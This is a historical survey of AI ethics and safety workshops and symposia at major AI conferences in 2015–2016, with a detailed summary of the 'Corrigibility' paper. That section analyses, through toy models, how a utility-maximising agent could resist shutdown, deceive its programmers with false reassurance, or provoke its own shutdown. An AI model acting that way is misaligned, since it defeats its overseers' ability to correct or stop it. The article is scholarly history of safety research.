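# AI safety workshops and symposia at AAAI, IJCAI, ICML and NeurIPS, 2015–2020

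## The conferences, the books and the available records

Between 2015 and 2020, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) held small meetings on the ethics and safety of their field, most of them at four large conferences. Two of these, the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), cover AI in general. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, abbreviated NIPS until 2018) concentrate on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Five popular books on the risks of AI appeared over roughly the same years, but the timing alone does not show that they led to the meetings.

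Computer scientists make their names largely through papers at the leading conferences, rather than in journals as in most sciences, and hiring committees look for papers in the conferences' main programmes. NeurIPS's *NIPS 2015 Call for Papers* describes that year's meeting as "highly selective", and Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2015 Venue Overview*, a compilation of conference statistics, lists 403 accepted papers out of 1,838 submissions, or 22 per cent. A workshop paper counts for much less on a CV, but a workshop provides a room, a date and an audience already at the conference. This probably mattered most for subjects that the main programme's reviewers did not yet know how to judge.

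### How a workshop comes about

Each conference appoints working researchers as workshop chairs, who publish a call for proposals some months ahead. In *Workshops at the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Wong (2014), one of the two chairs for the January 2015 conference, asked for proposals of about two pages that described the topic, explained why it was of interest at the time, sketched a format, listed potential attendees and named an organising committee of three or four people. IJCAI (2019) also required a draft call for papers, a tentative list of reviewers, and organisers from more than one institution.

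The IJCAI chairs chose workshops by weighing the topic's interest to the likely audience, the balance of topics across all workshops, the organisers' experience and, for a returning workshop, its past attendance. By 2019 NeurIPS had a more elaborate procedure, in which reviewers wrote assessments against published criteria, including the topic's "intellectual excitement", and four chairs settled the list by consensus without adding up scores. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported that NeurIPS received 140 proposals for 2018 and 111 for 2019, of which the chairs accepted 51.

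The conferences had different rules on repeat workshops, which affected which series could last. Wong and his co-chair ruled out topics that already had regular meetings, while IJCAI's chairs welcomed continuations. In 2019, NeurIPS's chairs neither favoured nor penalised a series for its history, but they expected some new organisers and an explanation of how the workshop differed from the hundreds before it. If two groups proposed similar ideas, IJCAI's chairs might ask them to merge, while NeurIPS's chairs would pick one and let its organisers decide whether to merge.

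Organisers can run an accepted workshop almost entirely as they choose. In 2016, ICML described its workshops as "largely autonomous from the main conference". A few chairs accept a workshop because they find its proposal promising. They do so before any papers have been submitted, so acceptance is not the conference's judgement of the papers.

The organisers then issue their own call for papers and review submissions quickly. ICML's suggested timetable for 2016 allowed two weeks between the submission deadline (2 May) and the decisions (16 May), and NeurIPS's *NIPS 2015 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* also set two weeks, in October. For the main programme that year, NeurIPS's *NIPS Meeting Dates 2015* gives a submission deadline of 5 June and a week in August for authors to answer their reviewers. Some workshop deadlines also came late enough for authors rejected from the main programme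 to submit. In 2019 NeurIPS advised organisers to close submissions around 9 September, several days after the main decisions, and AAAI ran a referral process for unsuccessful papers in 2014.

A workshop usually lasts a day. NIPS allowed seven hours of meetings and recommended at most twelve talks, with time for debate. It did not pay speakers' travel costs, but each accepted workshop could name four people per day for free registration. The chairs noted that some workshops had found outside money to bring in speakers. ICML asked proposers whether their funding was secure. An organisation with a modest budget could therefore make a visible difference to a workshop on a subject that interested it, without having any say in the conference.

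The lead time, the number of months from the proposal deadline to the event, varied a good deal. Besides the dates from the calls above, the table includes those from IJCAI's 2016 call and two NeurIPS calls, *NIPS 2015 Call for Symposia* and *NIPS 2016 Call for Post-Conference Symposia & Workshops*.

| Event | Proposals due | First day of event | Lead time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-15 workshops | 1 June 2014 | 25 January 2015 | 7.8 |
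| NIPS 2015 symposia | 1 July 2015 | 10 December 2015 | 5.3 |
| NIPS 2015 workshops | 18 July 2015 | 11 December 2015 | 4.8 |
| ICML 2016 workshops | 12 February 2016 | 23 June 2016 | 4.3 |
| IJCAI-16 workshops | 3 November 2015 | 9 July 2016 | 8.2 |
| NIPS 2016 symposia and workshops | 18 July 2016 | 8 December 2016 | 4.7 |
| IJCAI-19 workshops | 15 January 2019 | 10 August 2019 | 6.8 |
| NeurIPS 2019 workshops | 3 June 2019 | 13 December 2019 | 6.3 |

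These figures are minimums because organisers must find one another and approach speakers before writing a proposal, and for a NIPS symposium most speakers had to have confirmed by then. A book published after the proposal deadline could still influence the talks and the size of the audience, but it could hardly have prompted the proposal unless the organisers had read a draft or heard the author speak.

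### Workshops, symposia and proceedings

NeurIPS revived the symposium in 2015 "as an experiment", with plans for up to three to run in parallel on the Thursday from 3 to 9 p.m., in space for about 1,200 people. The general chairs wanted each to cover a single broad theme on an established topic, and they recommended a programme of invited speakers. Workshops were for narrower, less settled topics, and the workshop chairs encouraged controversial issues and open problems. NeurIPS announced thirty-eight workshops and three symposia that year. In 2016 one symposium room held 4,500 people and the others up to 1,300, while most workshop rooms held at most 300. A symposium could therefore reach a much larger share of the conference than most workshops could.

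AAAI, by contrast, uses "symposium" for spring and fall meetings held at a different time and place from its main conference. It held the 2019 fall series over three days in November in Arlington, Virginia, nine months after the main conference in Honolulu.

Whether and where workshop papers were published also depended on the conference. AAAI collected them into technical reports, and AAAI (2015) still lists a volume entitled "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics" among that year's workshop papers. Other organisers have used CEUR, a free online series of workshop proceedings. Many workshops at the machine learning conferences published no citable volume. The organisers of a 2019 NeurIPS workshop on machine learning with guarantees planned no formal proceedings and put abstracts and posters on the workshop's website. AI for Social Good's *Call for Papers*, for another workshop at the same conference,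 explains that the organisers would not archive accepted papers so that authors could publish them elsewhere.

That freedom suits researchers who hope to present the same work in a main programme later, but it means that a count of published workshop papers will overstate activity at AAAI and IJCAI relative to ICML and NeurIPS.

### Ethics, safety and alignment

Organisers described their subject with three overlapping labels. AI ethics is the study of how people should use AI and how machines could follow moral rules. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing unintended harm, and it covers both today's systems and hypothetical ones with superhuman abilities. Value alignment, a narrower term, means making a system's objectives match what the people it serves want. This is difficult because a system pursues the objective its designer specifies, even if the designer has left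 something out. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could earn a high reward by covering its camera.

A workshop's title is a poor guide to which of these its participants discussed. For example, the five chairs of AAAI's Artificial Intelligence Safety workshop (SafeAI) in January 2019 came from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, the French research institute CEA LIST and three universities. They invited papers on safety standards and certification, legal liability, and experience with cars and health care. They also invited papers on reward hacking (when a system finds a way to score well without doing the task), corrigibility (a system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its makers) and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's). The chairs also asked how to make systems "more ethically aligned",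 so the workshop's one title covered all three labels.

SafeAI's entry requirements were loose enough to allow this variety. Authors could send a full technical paper of six to eight pages, a position paper of two to four, or a one-page proposal for a talk, and two or three reviewers read each paper. Another workshop in the same programme, on dependable and secure machine learning, took papers on testing, attacks against learning systems and the sensitivity of those systems to changes in data. Much of that work would have fitted SafeAI equally well. Anyone who counts workshops by the word "safety" will miss this work, and will treat papers that may have little in common as one subject.

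### The five books

| Book | Author | First published | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 3 July 2014 | A machine far more intelligent than people would be hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of its goals, so the control problem needs a solution beforehand. |
| *Life 3.0* | Max Tegmark, physicist | Late August 2017 (29 August in the United States) | AI could transform life on Earth and beyond, and people should decide what future they want and do the safety research while there is time. |
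| *Human Compatible* | Stuart Russell, computer scientist | 8 October 2019 | Machines that pursue fixed objectives are dangerous by design; they should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. |
| *The Precipice* | Toby Ord, philosopher | 5 March 2020 | Humanity is living through a period of unusually high risk to its whole future, and AI out of line with human values is the largest single source of that risk. |
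| *The Alignment Problem* | Brian Christian, writer | 6 October 2020 | Learning systems already depart from their makers' intentions, and the failures of today belong to the same problem as the feared failures of more powerful systems. |

The British and American editions of *Superintelligence* came out two months apart. In a mailing-list message of 16 July, also titled *Superintelligence*, BillK (2014) copied Amazon's British date of 3 July and noted that American buyers would have to wait until 3 September. NetGalley's listing for reviewers, *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the same American date. Any test of the book's influence should use the British date, because it is the earlier of the two.

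Leading AI researchers had taken up the subject before any of these books appeared. In 2008 the president of AAAI convened a panel on long-term AI futures, which met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion" and large-scale loss of control, and a shared wish for more research on verifying how complex systems behave. Some five years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman described a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to progress in machine perception.

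### What the records can show

Calls and programmes are the best-preserved records. They give dates, organisers and intentions, but they were written before the event, and plans change. AAAI's programme for 2019 lists sixteen workshops, while *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference*, a collection of organisers' accounts printed afterwards in AAAI's magazine, describes a programme of fifteen. Published proceedings reliably show what authors wrote and organisers accepted, but they usually leave out the invited talks and panels, which were often the main attraction. Video is available for only some of these sessions, since NIPS had money in 2015 to record only a limited number of workshops.

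Organisers' reports are the best source for what people discussed, but organisers seldom describe their own workshop as a failure, especially if they hope to run it again. Participants' accounts, mostly blog posts, can be franker about the mood at a workshop. However, each gives only one person's impression, and people who write up a workshop on AI risk tend to be those who already cared about the subject.

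Sponsors and allied organisations wrote many of the accounts that remain. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI and has funded research on them, hosts a page on one of the 2015 NIPS symposia with biographies of the speakers and organisers. The page is good evidence of who took part, but weaker evidence of how other conference attendees received the event, because the institute had a strong reason to present the subject as one that eminent people took seriously.

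Attendance is the largest gap in the records. Conferences published total registrations, but hardly anyone recorded how many people were in a particular room. AAAI's usual range of 25 to 65 participants was a planning figure, and the capacities of the NIPS rooms give only upper limits. Some counts must have existed, because IJCAI asked the proposers of returning workshops for approximate attendance and the numbers of papers submitted and accepted. Proposers sent those figures to the chairs in their proposals, which the conferences did not usually publish.

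## 2015: the first AAAI workshop on AI and ethics, and a symposium at NIPS

### Fourteen papers in Austin

AAAI held its annual conference in winter for the first time in January 2015, in Austin, Texas. Several sessions, including the workshop on AI and ethics, dealt with the effects of AI on society. Koenig, Bonet and colleagues (2015), in *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, mention a tutorial on technological unemployment and an invited talk on what people will do if machines can do almost any work. They also mention a debate on autonomous weapons between the roboticist Ron Arkin and Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, chaired by Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University. Albrecht, Beck and colleagues (2015), in *Reports on the 2015 AAAI workshop series*, list sixteen workshops for 25 and 26 January, on subjects from computer poker to public health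 on the web. The ethics workshop ran for the whole of 25 January.

Toby Walsh, the computer scientist who chaired the workshop, edited its papers as AAAI technical report WS-15-02. *AAAI Workshop* (2015), an entry in the online computer science bibliography dblp, lists fourteen papers with their authors, and AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* lists the same fourteen titles. The table groups the papers by subject, judged mostly from their titles, so the categories are rough.

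| Subject | Papers | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term safety | 5 | Accepting correction; selecting values; corrupted reward signals; learning human concepts; physics and the goals of a "friendly" AI |
| Moral dilemmas and conflicts | 4 | Care for patients; conflicts among software agents; human-robot teams; lying in order to persuade |
| Secrecy and access to information | 2 | Agents that hide information; the ease of "burning" books without fire |
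| Verified ethical robots | 1 | Proof that a robot's choices respect stated priorities |
| Teaching | 1 | Science fiction in courses on AI ethics |
| Jobs | 1 | The future of work, education and leisure |

Five papers were about long-term safety, more than any other subject, although the workshop's title did not mention it. Only seven of the 43 authors wrote those five papers, while one of the papers on moral conflicts had nineteen authors. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote or co-wrote two of the five. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote another, more than two years before he published *Life 3.0*.

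Louise Dennis, who presented the paper on verified robots, described the day in *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015), a post on her research group's blog at the University of Liverpool. She recalled that nearly all the talks used the trolley problem, a thought experiment that goes back to a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In Dennis's version, a train is heading for five people, and someone at a lever can divert it to another track, where it will kill one person instead. Philosophers use the case to ask whether causing a death is worse than allowing one, and how much the number of deaths matters. "Nearly all" must be an exaggeration if it refers to all fourteen papers, but it may well fit the talks on moral conflicts.

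The speakers added a computer to the trolley problem. Marco Guerini, Fabio Pianesi and Oliviero Stock asked what a machine that only advises the person at the lever may acceptably say. Could it lie that nobody is on the second track if this would save four lives overall, or tell the person that they will become a hero? Julien Collart and his co-authors planned an experiment on people who can override a machine's decision. They wanted to know what makes someone trust a computer so much that they accept its decisions without applying their own judgement.

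Michael Anderson and Susan Anderson chose a more ordinary dilemma from home health care. When a patient has not taken their medication, a care robot must either respect the patient's wishes or, if the lapse is serious enough, inform a professional. The Andersons proposed to train the system to make this judgment from particular cases. A board of ethicists would decide the same cases as the computer, in what the Andersons called an ethical Turing test, and the computer would use the ethicists' explanations to refine its principle. The result would depend heavily on who sat on the board, and the approach assumes that ethicists agree often enough for the computer to learn something consistent from them.

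Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield started from an earlier robot of Winfield's rather than from dilemmas. The robot could decide to collide with a person to stop them from falling into a hole. A filter removed every option in which the robot avoided the person, because in all of those the person fell. The team turned this into a simple interface in which a programmer states ethical priorities. They then used model checking, a method that searches a program's possible states for violations of a rule, to prove that the interface filtered choices as the programmer intended. Other participants liked the idea that a machine must behave ethically and that people must also be able to know that it will. But the proof covers only the filter, not whether the programmer chose the right priorities or whether the robot will correctly predict who is about to fall.

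Discussion after Dennis's talk focused mostly on whether ethics could remain a separate layer in more complicated situations. Many attendees preferred to give a machine a single utility function, which would score each option on ethical and practical considerations together, and have it choose the highest-scoring one. The Andersons' learning method suits this design. However, Dennis noted that during training such a machine might avoid situations in which a human trainer would make it take a lower-scoring option. She added that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues were already working on this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015).

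### The shutdown button

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the paper with Armstrong, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI also paid for the research. The workshop's organisers had accepted the paper by 18 October 2014, according to *New paper*, a MIRI blog post of that date. *Superintelligence* had appeared in Britain three and a half months earlier. The paper takes two terms from Bostrom's book, but its main premise relies on articles that Stephen Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom published between 2008 and 2012.

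According to Soares and colleagues, a corrigible agent must accept correction or shutdown, and should preferably help its programmers. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage, and any new agents it builds should be corrigible too.

The paper acknowledges that programmers can simply stop and edit the AI systems of 2015, but it is concerned with systems intelligent enough to interfere. Consider an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function U, meaning the average of its possible scores weighted by their probability. The programmers discover a mistake and want to replace U with another function, U\*. The agent evaluates that plan by U, and a future in which it pursues U\* usually scores poorly on U. This is true even if the agent understands that the programmers meant to give it U\* from the start.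 The agent therefore has an incentive to resist the change, or to behave as if it pursued U\* until it is too powerful for anyone to correct. Bostrom calls the latter a "treacherous turn".

Soares and colleagues reject two obvious remedies. One is to make the agent uncertain about its own utility function, so that it learns from people what to pursue. Stuart Russell later built *Human Compatible* around a similar proposal. Soares and colleagues object that the programmers may also make mistakes in the rule the agent uses to resolve its uncertainty. In their deliberately crude example, an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants please people more, but would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging them.

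Alternatively, the programmers could penalize the agent for deceiving them, blocking the off switch and so on. The agent would then have an incentive to look for ways of influencing them that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. The authors think a system that runs such a search is badly designed even if the search fails. They compare the penalties to a cooling element that an engineer adds to a toaster because it burns the bread.

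To study the problem in a manageable form, the authors reduce correction to a button that tells the agent to shut down. Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action, a₁. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, that includes whether they pressed it. Then the agent takes its last action, a₂, which may be to shut down. The programmers have written a utility function Uₙ for normal operation, which may contain errors, and another, Uₛ, that rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two into a single function U that meets five requirements:

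1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to do so.
4. It builds other agents, or successors to itself, only if they obey shutdown commands as well.
5. In all other respects it maximises Uₙ.

The obvious combination is to use Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ if somebody does. Under Uₛ the agent gets a fixed score c for shutting down and a lower score for anything else, so it always shuts down after a press. What it does before then depends on c. As an invented example, suppose that normal operation gives a utility of 10 and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. By giving up 1 unit of utility, the agent can falsely reassure them, lowering the probability to 0.1, or alarm them, raising it to 0.9. The agent's expected utility is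 then as follows.

| Score for shutting down (c) | Leave the programmers alone | Reassure them falsely | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

When c is 0, false reassurance yields 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and honest conduct yields 5, so the agent deceives its programmers to stay switched on. When c is 20, it does better to provoke a shutdown. The programmers installed the button to stop an agent that behaves badly, so an agent that cannot reach the button itself could do harm on purpose to make them press it. Soares and colleagues prove in general that a low enough c produces the first kind of manipulation and a high enough c produces the second.

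The agent leaves the programmers alone only when c is close enough to the value of normal operation, which in this example means between 7.75 and 10.25. The range narrows towards 10 as manipulation becomes easier, and no fixed value of c is sure to stay within it. The programmers may not know the value of normal operation when they build the agent, and that value changes as events unfold. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery has more to lose from a shutdown, so it gains an incentive to prevent one. After a heavy loss, it would have an incentive to cause one.

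Armstrong had devised a technique called utility indifference, which replaces the fixed number with a correction that moves with the agent's prospects. In the three-step model it looks like this:

> U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₙ(a₁, o, a₂), if nobody presses the button
>
> U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₛ(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁), if somebody presses it
>
> f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁]

Here E is the expected value of a utility function, given the condition after the bar and the agent's action a₁. If the button is pressed, the agent receives the correction f, which equals the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, minus the utility it expects from shutting down. If the agent expects 10 from normal operation and 1 from a shutdown after one action, f is 9, and it expects a total of 10 in either case. If it expects 100 from normal operation and 1 from a shutdown after another action,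 f is 99, and it expects a total of 100 in either case.

The term f is the same for every possible last action, so it cannot affect which of them scores highest. This resolves the apparent circularity in the definition, where f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. After a press, the agent acts exactly as if it were maximising Uₛ alone, and shuts down. Before a press, it will not accept any loss, however small, merely to change the probability of a press. It acts just like an agent that maximises Uₙ and is certain that nobody will ever press the button.

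That certainty causes the problem. Suppose the agent is about to write control software for heavy construction machinery. It can include code that stops the machines safely on a shutdown command, or save a little effort by leaving the code out. If it includes the code, normal operation is worth 99 and a shutdown is worth 0. If it leaves the code out, normal operation is worth 100 and a shutdown, with the machines still running, is worth −1,000. The correction is 99 in the first case and 1,100 in the second. After correction, the agent expects 99 from including the code and 100 from leaving it out, whether or not the button is pressed, so it leaves the code out. The worse the shutdown would be, the more f adds to compensate for it. *Utility indifference*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a rule of thumb that would have warned of this problem: never put a minus sign in front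 of a utility function.

The paper's numerical example is a coin toss. Under Uₙ the agent gets 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. But it could build a small mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of Uₙ without a press is 10. The correction raises the value of a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

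In more serious settings, by the same calculation, the agent does best by taking wild gambles and arranging for the button to be pressed after any disappointing outcome. An agent without access to the button could commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go badly, so that its programmers shut it down. If the programmers tend to shut it down after very good news, as measured by Uₙ, it has an incentive to change the programmers.

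Soares and colleagues think the fault in the coin example may be fixable. The agent treats a commitment to shut down after bad news as if it prevented the bad news, a mistake familiar from debates in decision theory. It might avoid this by considering what its action would cause instead of what it would indicate. The machinery example seems harder to them because compensation is central to the technique. Armstrong's own version avoids that failure, but an agent that uses it behaves as if it had false beliefs and accepts bad bets.

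The five requirements also conflict with one another. An agent must sometimes give up a little of Uₙ to protect its shutdown behaviour, and nobody had specified how much. If it were willing to give up any amount, it could use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear for an agent that is halfway through putting up a building. If it drops control of its cranes at once, it may endanger people nearby, but dismantling the site safely would require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

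For these reasons the authors call the problem wide open. They show that a particular family of utility functions fails and suggest that no simple combination of Uₙ and Uₛ may work, but they do not prove that the problem has no solution. Their argument applies only to agents that maximise expected utility, and they expect that the eventual theory may look nothing like their model. They also do not plan to attach buttons to real machines. Given these limits, their practical conclusion is rather strong. They write that a failure to produce corrigible agents seems sufficient reason to give up on a project. The paper's main merit is that it turned a vague worry about machines that resist control into precise requirements, which other researchers could try to meet or show to be inconsistent.

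### Puerto Rico and two open letters

Three weeks before the Austin workshop, the Future of Life Institute had held a conference in San Juan for AI researchers from universities and companies, and experts in economics, law and ethics. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), it ran from 2 to 5 January and aimed to find research directions that would maximise the future benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. The institute kept the press out and applied the Chatham House Rule, so nobody could repeat a participant's remarks without permission. This probably made it easier for researchers to speak frankly about a subject that many colleagues still found far-fetched, but it also left little public record of who disagreed with whom.

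More is known about the guest list. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of participants' biographies, includes Armstrong. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, also names the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, Dietterich, and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. It lists the writer Sam Harris too, but a reader replied that he was missing from the linked list, so the post is not a reliable source for any single name.

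The meeting produced an open letter with an attached list of research priorities. The letter called for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial as well as more capable. It did not ask anyone to stop or slow their work, so people with very different views of the long-term danger could sign it.

The year's other open letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. AI researchers released it as IJCAI's technical conference opened in Buenos Aires. IJCAI (2014) had scheduled its workshops for 25 to 27 July 2015, immediately before the technical conference. In deciding whether to sign, some researchers had to consider whether such weapons could ever be developed responsibly, whether the same technology had valuable civilian uses, and what would happen to other AI work that depended on military funding.

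The weapons letter was about a use of AI that governments could forbid, while the January letter was about properties that researchers did not yet know how to build into AI systems. Participants in Austin had discussed both subjects; Dennis also recalled talk of a ban on autonomous weapons that Human Rights Watch was proposing. Neither subject was an established topic at the machine learning conferences.

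### "Algorithms Among Us"

NIPS had run symposia in earlier years, but its organisers dropped them when the conference moved to Lake Tahoe. The 2015 committee brought them back partly because a few large subjects, deep learning in particular, might crowd out the rest of the meeting. By then some machine learning researchers also wanted to take part in the public argument about superintelligent machines. At the 2014 conference banquet, a few had agreed that if they kept quiet, others would speak for them.

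Michael Osborne, Adrian Weller and Murray Shanahan proposed a symposium on the societal impacts of machine learning, and the committee chose it as one of that year's three NIPS symposia. The official programme lists it for 10 December (NeurIPS, *Algorithms Among Us*). The organisers listed privacy, military robotics, employment and liability as the main areas of concern, but not superintelligence (Imperial College London, *Algorithms Among Us*, 2015). Their reasons were partly defensive. They warned that researchers "must engage with public discourse so as not to become the victim of it", and gave genetic engineering as an example of a field that had failed to do so.

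The organisers' backgrounds, as described on the Future of Life Institute's page, partly explain the choice of subjects. Osborne, of Oxford, had organised three NIPS workshops on technical topics and also studied how computerisation affects employment. Weller was a machine learning researcher at Cambridge who had previously worked in trading and investment. Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, had advised the makers of the film *Ex Machina* and had a book on the technological singularity due out that August. The institute co-sponsored the symposium, and Richard Mallah, who worked for the institute, helped to set it up and later sat on one of the panels. The organisers also planned a poster session and intended to invite contributions from researchers the institute funded.

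The programme below comes from *NIPS 2015* (2015), a page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The programme has no slot for the posters.

| Start | Session | Speakers | Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | Overview | Tom Dietterich | |
| 15:10 | Talk on economic issues | Erik Brynjolfsson | |
| 15:30 | Talk on legal issues | Ian Kerr | |
| 15:50 | Panel: near-term issues | Dietterich, Kerr, Brynjolfsson, Finale Doshi-Velez, Neil Lawrence, Cynthia Dwork | Michael Osborne |
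| 17:00 | Panel: whether, how and when human-level AI will arrive | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Gary Marcus, Shane Legg, Dietterich | Murray Shanahan |
| 19:00 | Talk | Nick Bostrom | |
| 19:20 | Talk: "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI" | Percy Liang | |
| 19:40 | Panel: research priorities for beneficial AI | LeCun, Ng, Bostrom, Dwork, Liang, Richard Mallah, Legg, Dietterich | Adrian Weller |

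Dietterich gave the opening overview, recorded in *Symposium* on Microsoft Research's website, and then joined all three panels. LeCun directed AI research at Facebook, Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, and Legg had co-founded DeepMind, which Google owned. Dwork worked at Microsoft. None of the Austin papers had an author from these four companies. At the symposium, people who ran or had founded some of the largest laboratories in the field spent the evening discussing long-term AI in front of their colleagues, at a conference with almost 4,000 attendees.

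Bostrom very probably spoke, seventeen months after *Superintelligence* came out. CSER lists his talk and his place on the last panel under the heading "Videos", and the Future of Life Institute had named him as a participant beforehand. The one reason for doubt is that Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher and member of the institute who helped to organise the symposium, does not mention him in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). But she also leaves out Dietterich, Brynjolfsson and Kerr, so the omission is weak evidence that he stayed away.

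Her post is the fullest source for the arguments, though she was friendly with one side. She describes lively debate on all three panels. Ng was already famous for saying that worrying about general AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and in Montreal he used Alpha Centauri instead. His main argument was that even superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, cannot predict anything five years ahead, so predictions about general AI over longer periods are useless.

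Shanahan, who was moderating, replied that if nobody knows anything about what happens after five years, nobody can rule out general AI within twenty. Ng's premise therefore does not support his comparison, because placing general AI as far off as overpopulation on Alpha Centauri is itself a confident long-range prediction. Shanahan's reply has limits too, since being unable to rule out an event does not make it likely enough to plan for. The important question for research is whether useful work can begin before anyone knows the date, and Ng conceded more on this than his joke implied. He endorsed long-term safety research, saying that it was not his cup of tea but that someone should be doing it.

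LeCun compared the path to general AI to a journey through foggy mountains, where travellers can see some of the peaks they must cross but not how many lie behind them. The comparison implies that an unknown number of problems would remain after the visible ones were solved, but it does not suggest, as Ng did, that general AI is very far away. LeCun also doubted that advanced AI would resemble human beings, and cautioned the audience against attributing human characteristics to it. This is a fair objection to stories about machines that crave power, but not to the argument in *Corrigibility*, which derives resistance to shutdown from expected-utility calculations and assumes no human motives.

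On the last panel Legg was more specific about what to study. Krakovna lists four of his recommendations:

- goal-system stability, or keeping a system's goals intact as the system changes;
- interruptibility, so that people can stop it safely;
- sandboxing or containment, which means running a system where it cannot affect the outside world;
- turning thought experiments, such as those in *Superintelligence*, into formal problems.

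Legg's list overlaps considerably with the work MIRI and Armstrong had presented in Austin. *Corrigibility* had treated the off switch roughly as Legg wanted thought experiments in general to be treated. The paper also shows a tension between two items on his list, because an agent with stable goals has, by default, an incentive to resist interruption. Legg thought the media exaggerated how close the danger from AI was, while the problems in safety research received too little thought and money.

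Judging by its title, Liang's talk was about the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do, a problem for ordinary software as well as for hypothetical superintelligence. The panellists discussed another subject of immediate practical interest, interpretability, which is the degree to which people can understand how a system reaches its results. They disagreed about whether it was worth having if it made systems less effective. LeCun thought its main benefit was robustness, and that better transfer learning (applying what a system has learned on one task to another) would provide this without making systems less effective. Liang answered that researchers must be able to explain their systems to the rest of the world, as a growing number of important applications rely on them. LeCun added that even decision trees, usually regarded as transparent, are not necessarily so. Dwork wanted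 a clearer definition of interpretability before anyone drew conclusions.

OpenAI announced its founding during the same conference, as a non-profit with a billion dollars in pledges and backers including Musk and Sam Altman. Its founders believed that AI breakthroughs would be safer in an organisation free of financial interests than in a few corporations, and they intended to publish their research openly. Krakovna approved of openness in the short and medium term but worried about its implications as researchers came closer to general AI. She quoted an OpenAI researcher who had said in an interview that OpenAI was under no obligation to share everything and would decide case by case.

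## 2016 to 2020: the ethics workshops and the conference that grew from them

### Grant holders in Phoenix

Toby Walsh chaired a second AAAI workshop, this time titled "AI, Ethics, and Society", on 13 February 2016 in Phoenix, Arizona. Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues (2016), in *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*, describe it as a response to growing interest in discussing these topics inside and outside AI research. The morning included seven talks and six posters. In the afternoon, about a dozen researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute gave short talks on their projects. Richard Mallah organized the afternoon session, two months after helping to set up the symposium at NIPS.

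The grants came from a $10 million donation by Elon Musk for research on safe and beneficial AI. A provisional schedule, the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016), lists thirteen projects and an introduction by Max Tegmark and Mallah on how they fitted together. The projects had little in common technically. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI was to speak on aligning superintelligence with human interests, Stuart Russell on value alignment, Manuela Veloso on how complex AI systems could explain themselves, and Percy Liang on how to detect such systems' failures.

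*AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* (Conn, 2016), the institute's own account, reports that two of the projects dealt with image recognition. Fuxin Li explained that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can still make a program misidentify it. Benjamin Rubinstein studied how small changes to one face can make a system mistake it for another person's. Security researchers already worked on attacks of this kind, so the programme probably funded some existing research under a new heading. It also gave those researchers a reason to attend the same workshop as people from MIRI.

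The day ended with an hour's panel on what to study next, and the two accounts disagree about who sat on it.

| Source | Panellists |
|---|---|
| Albrecht and colleagues | Stuart Russell, Vincent Conitzer, David Parkes, Percy Liang, Stefano Ermon, Benjamin Rubinstein |
| Conn | Francesca Rossi, Nate Soares, Thomas Dietterich, Roman Yampolskiy, Stefano Ermon, Vincent Conitzer, Benjamin Rubinstein |

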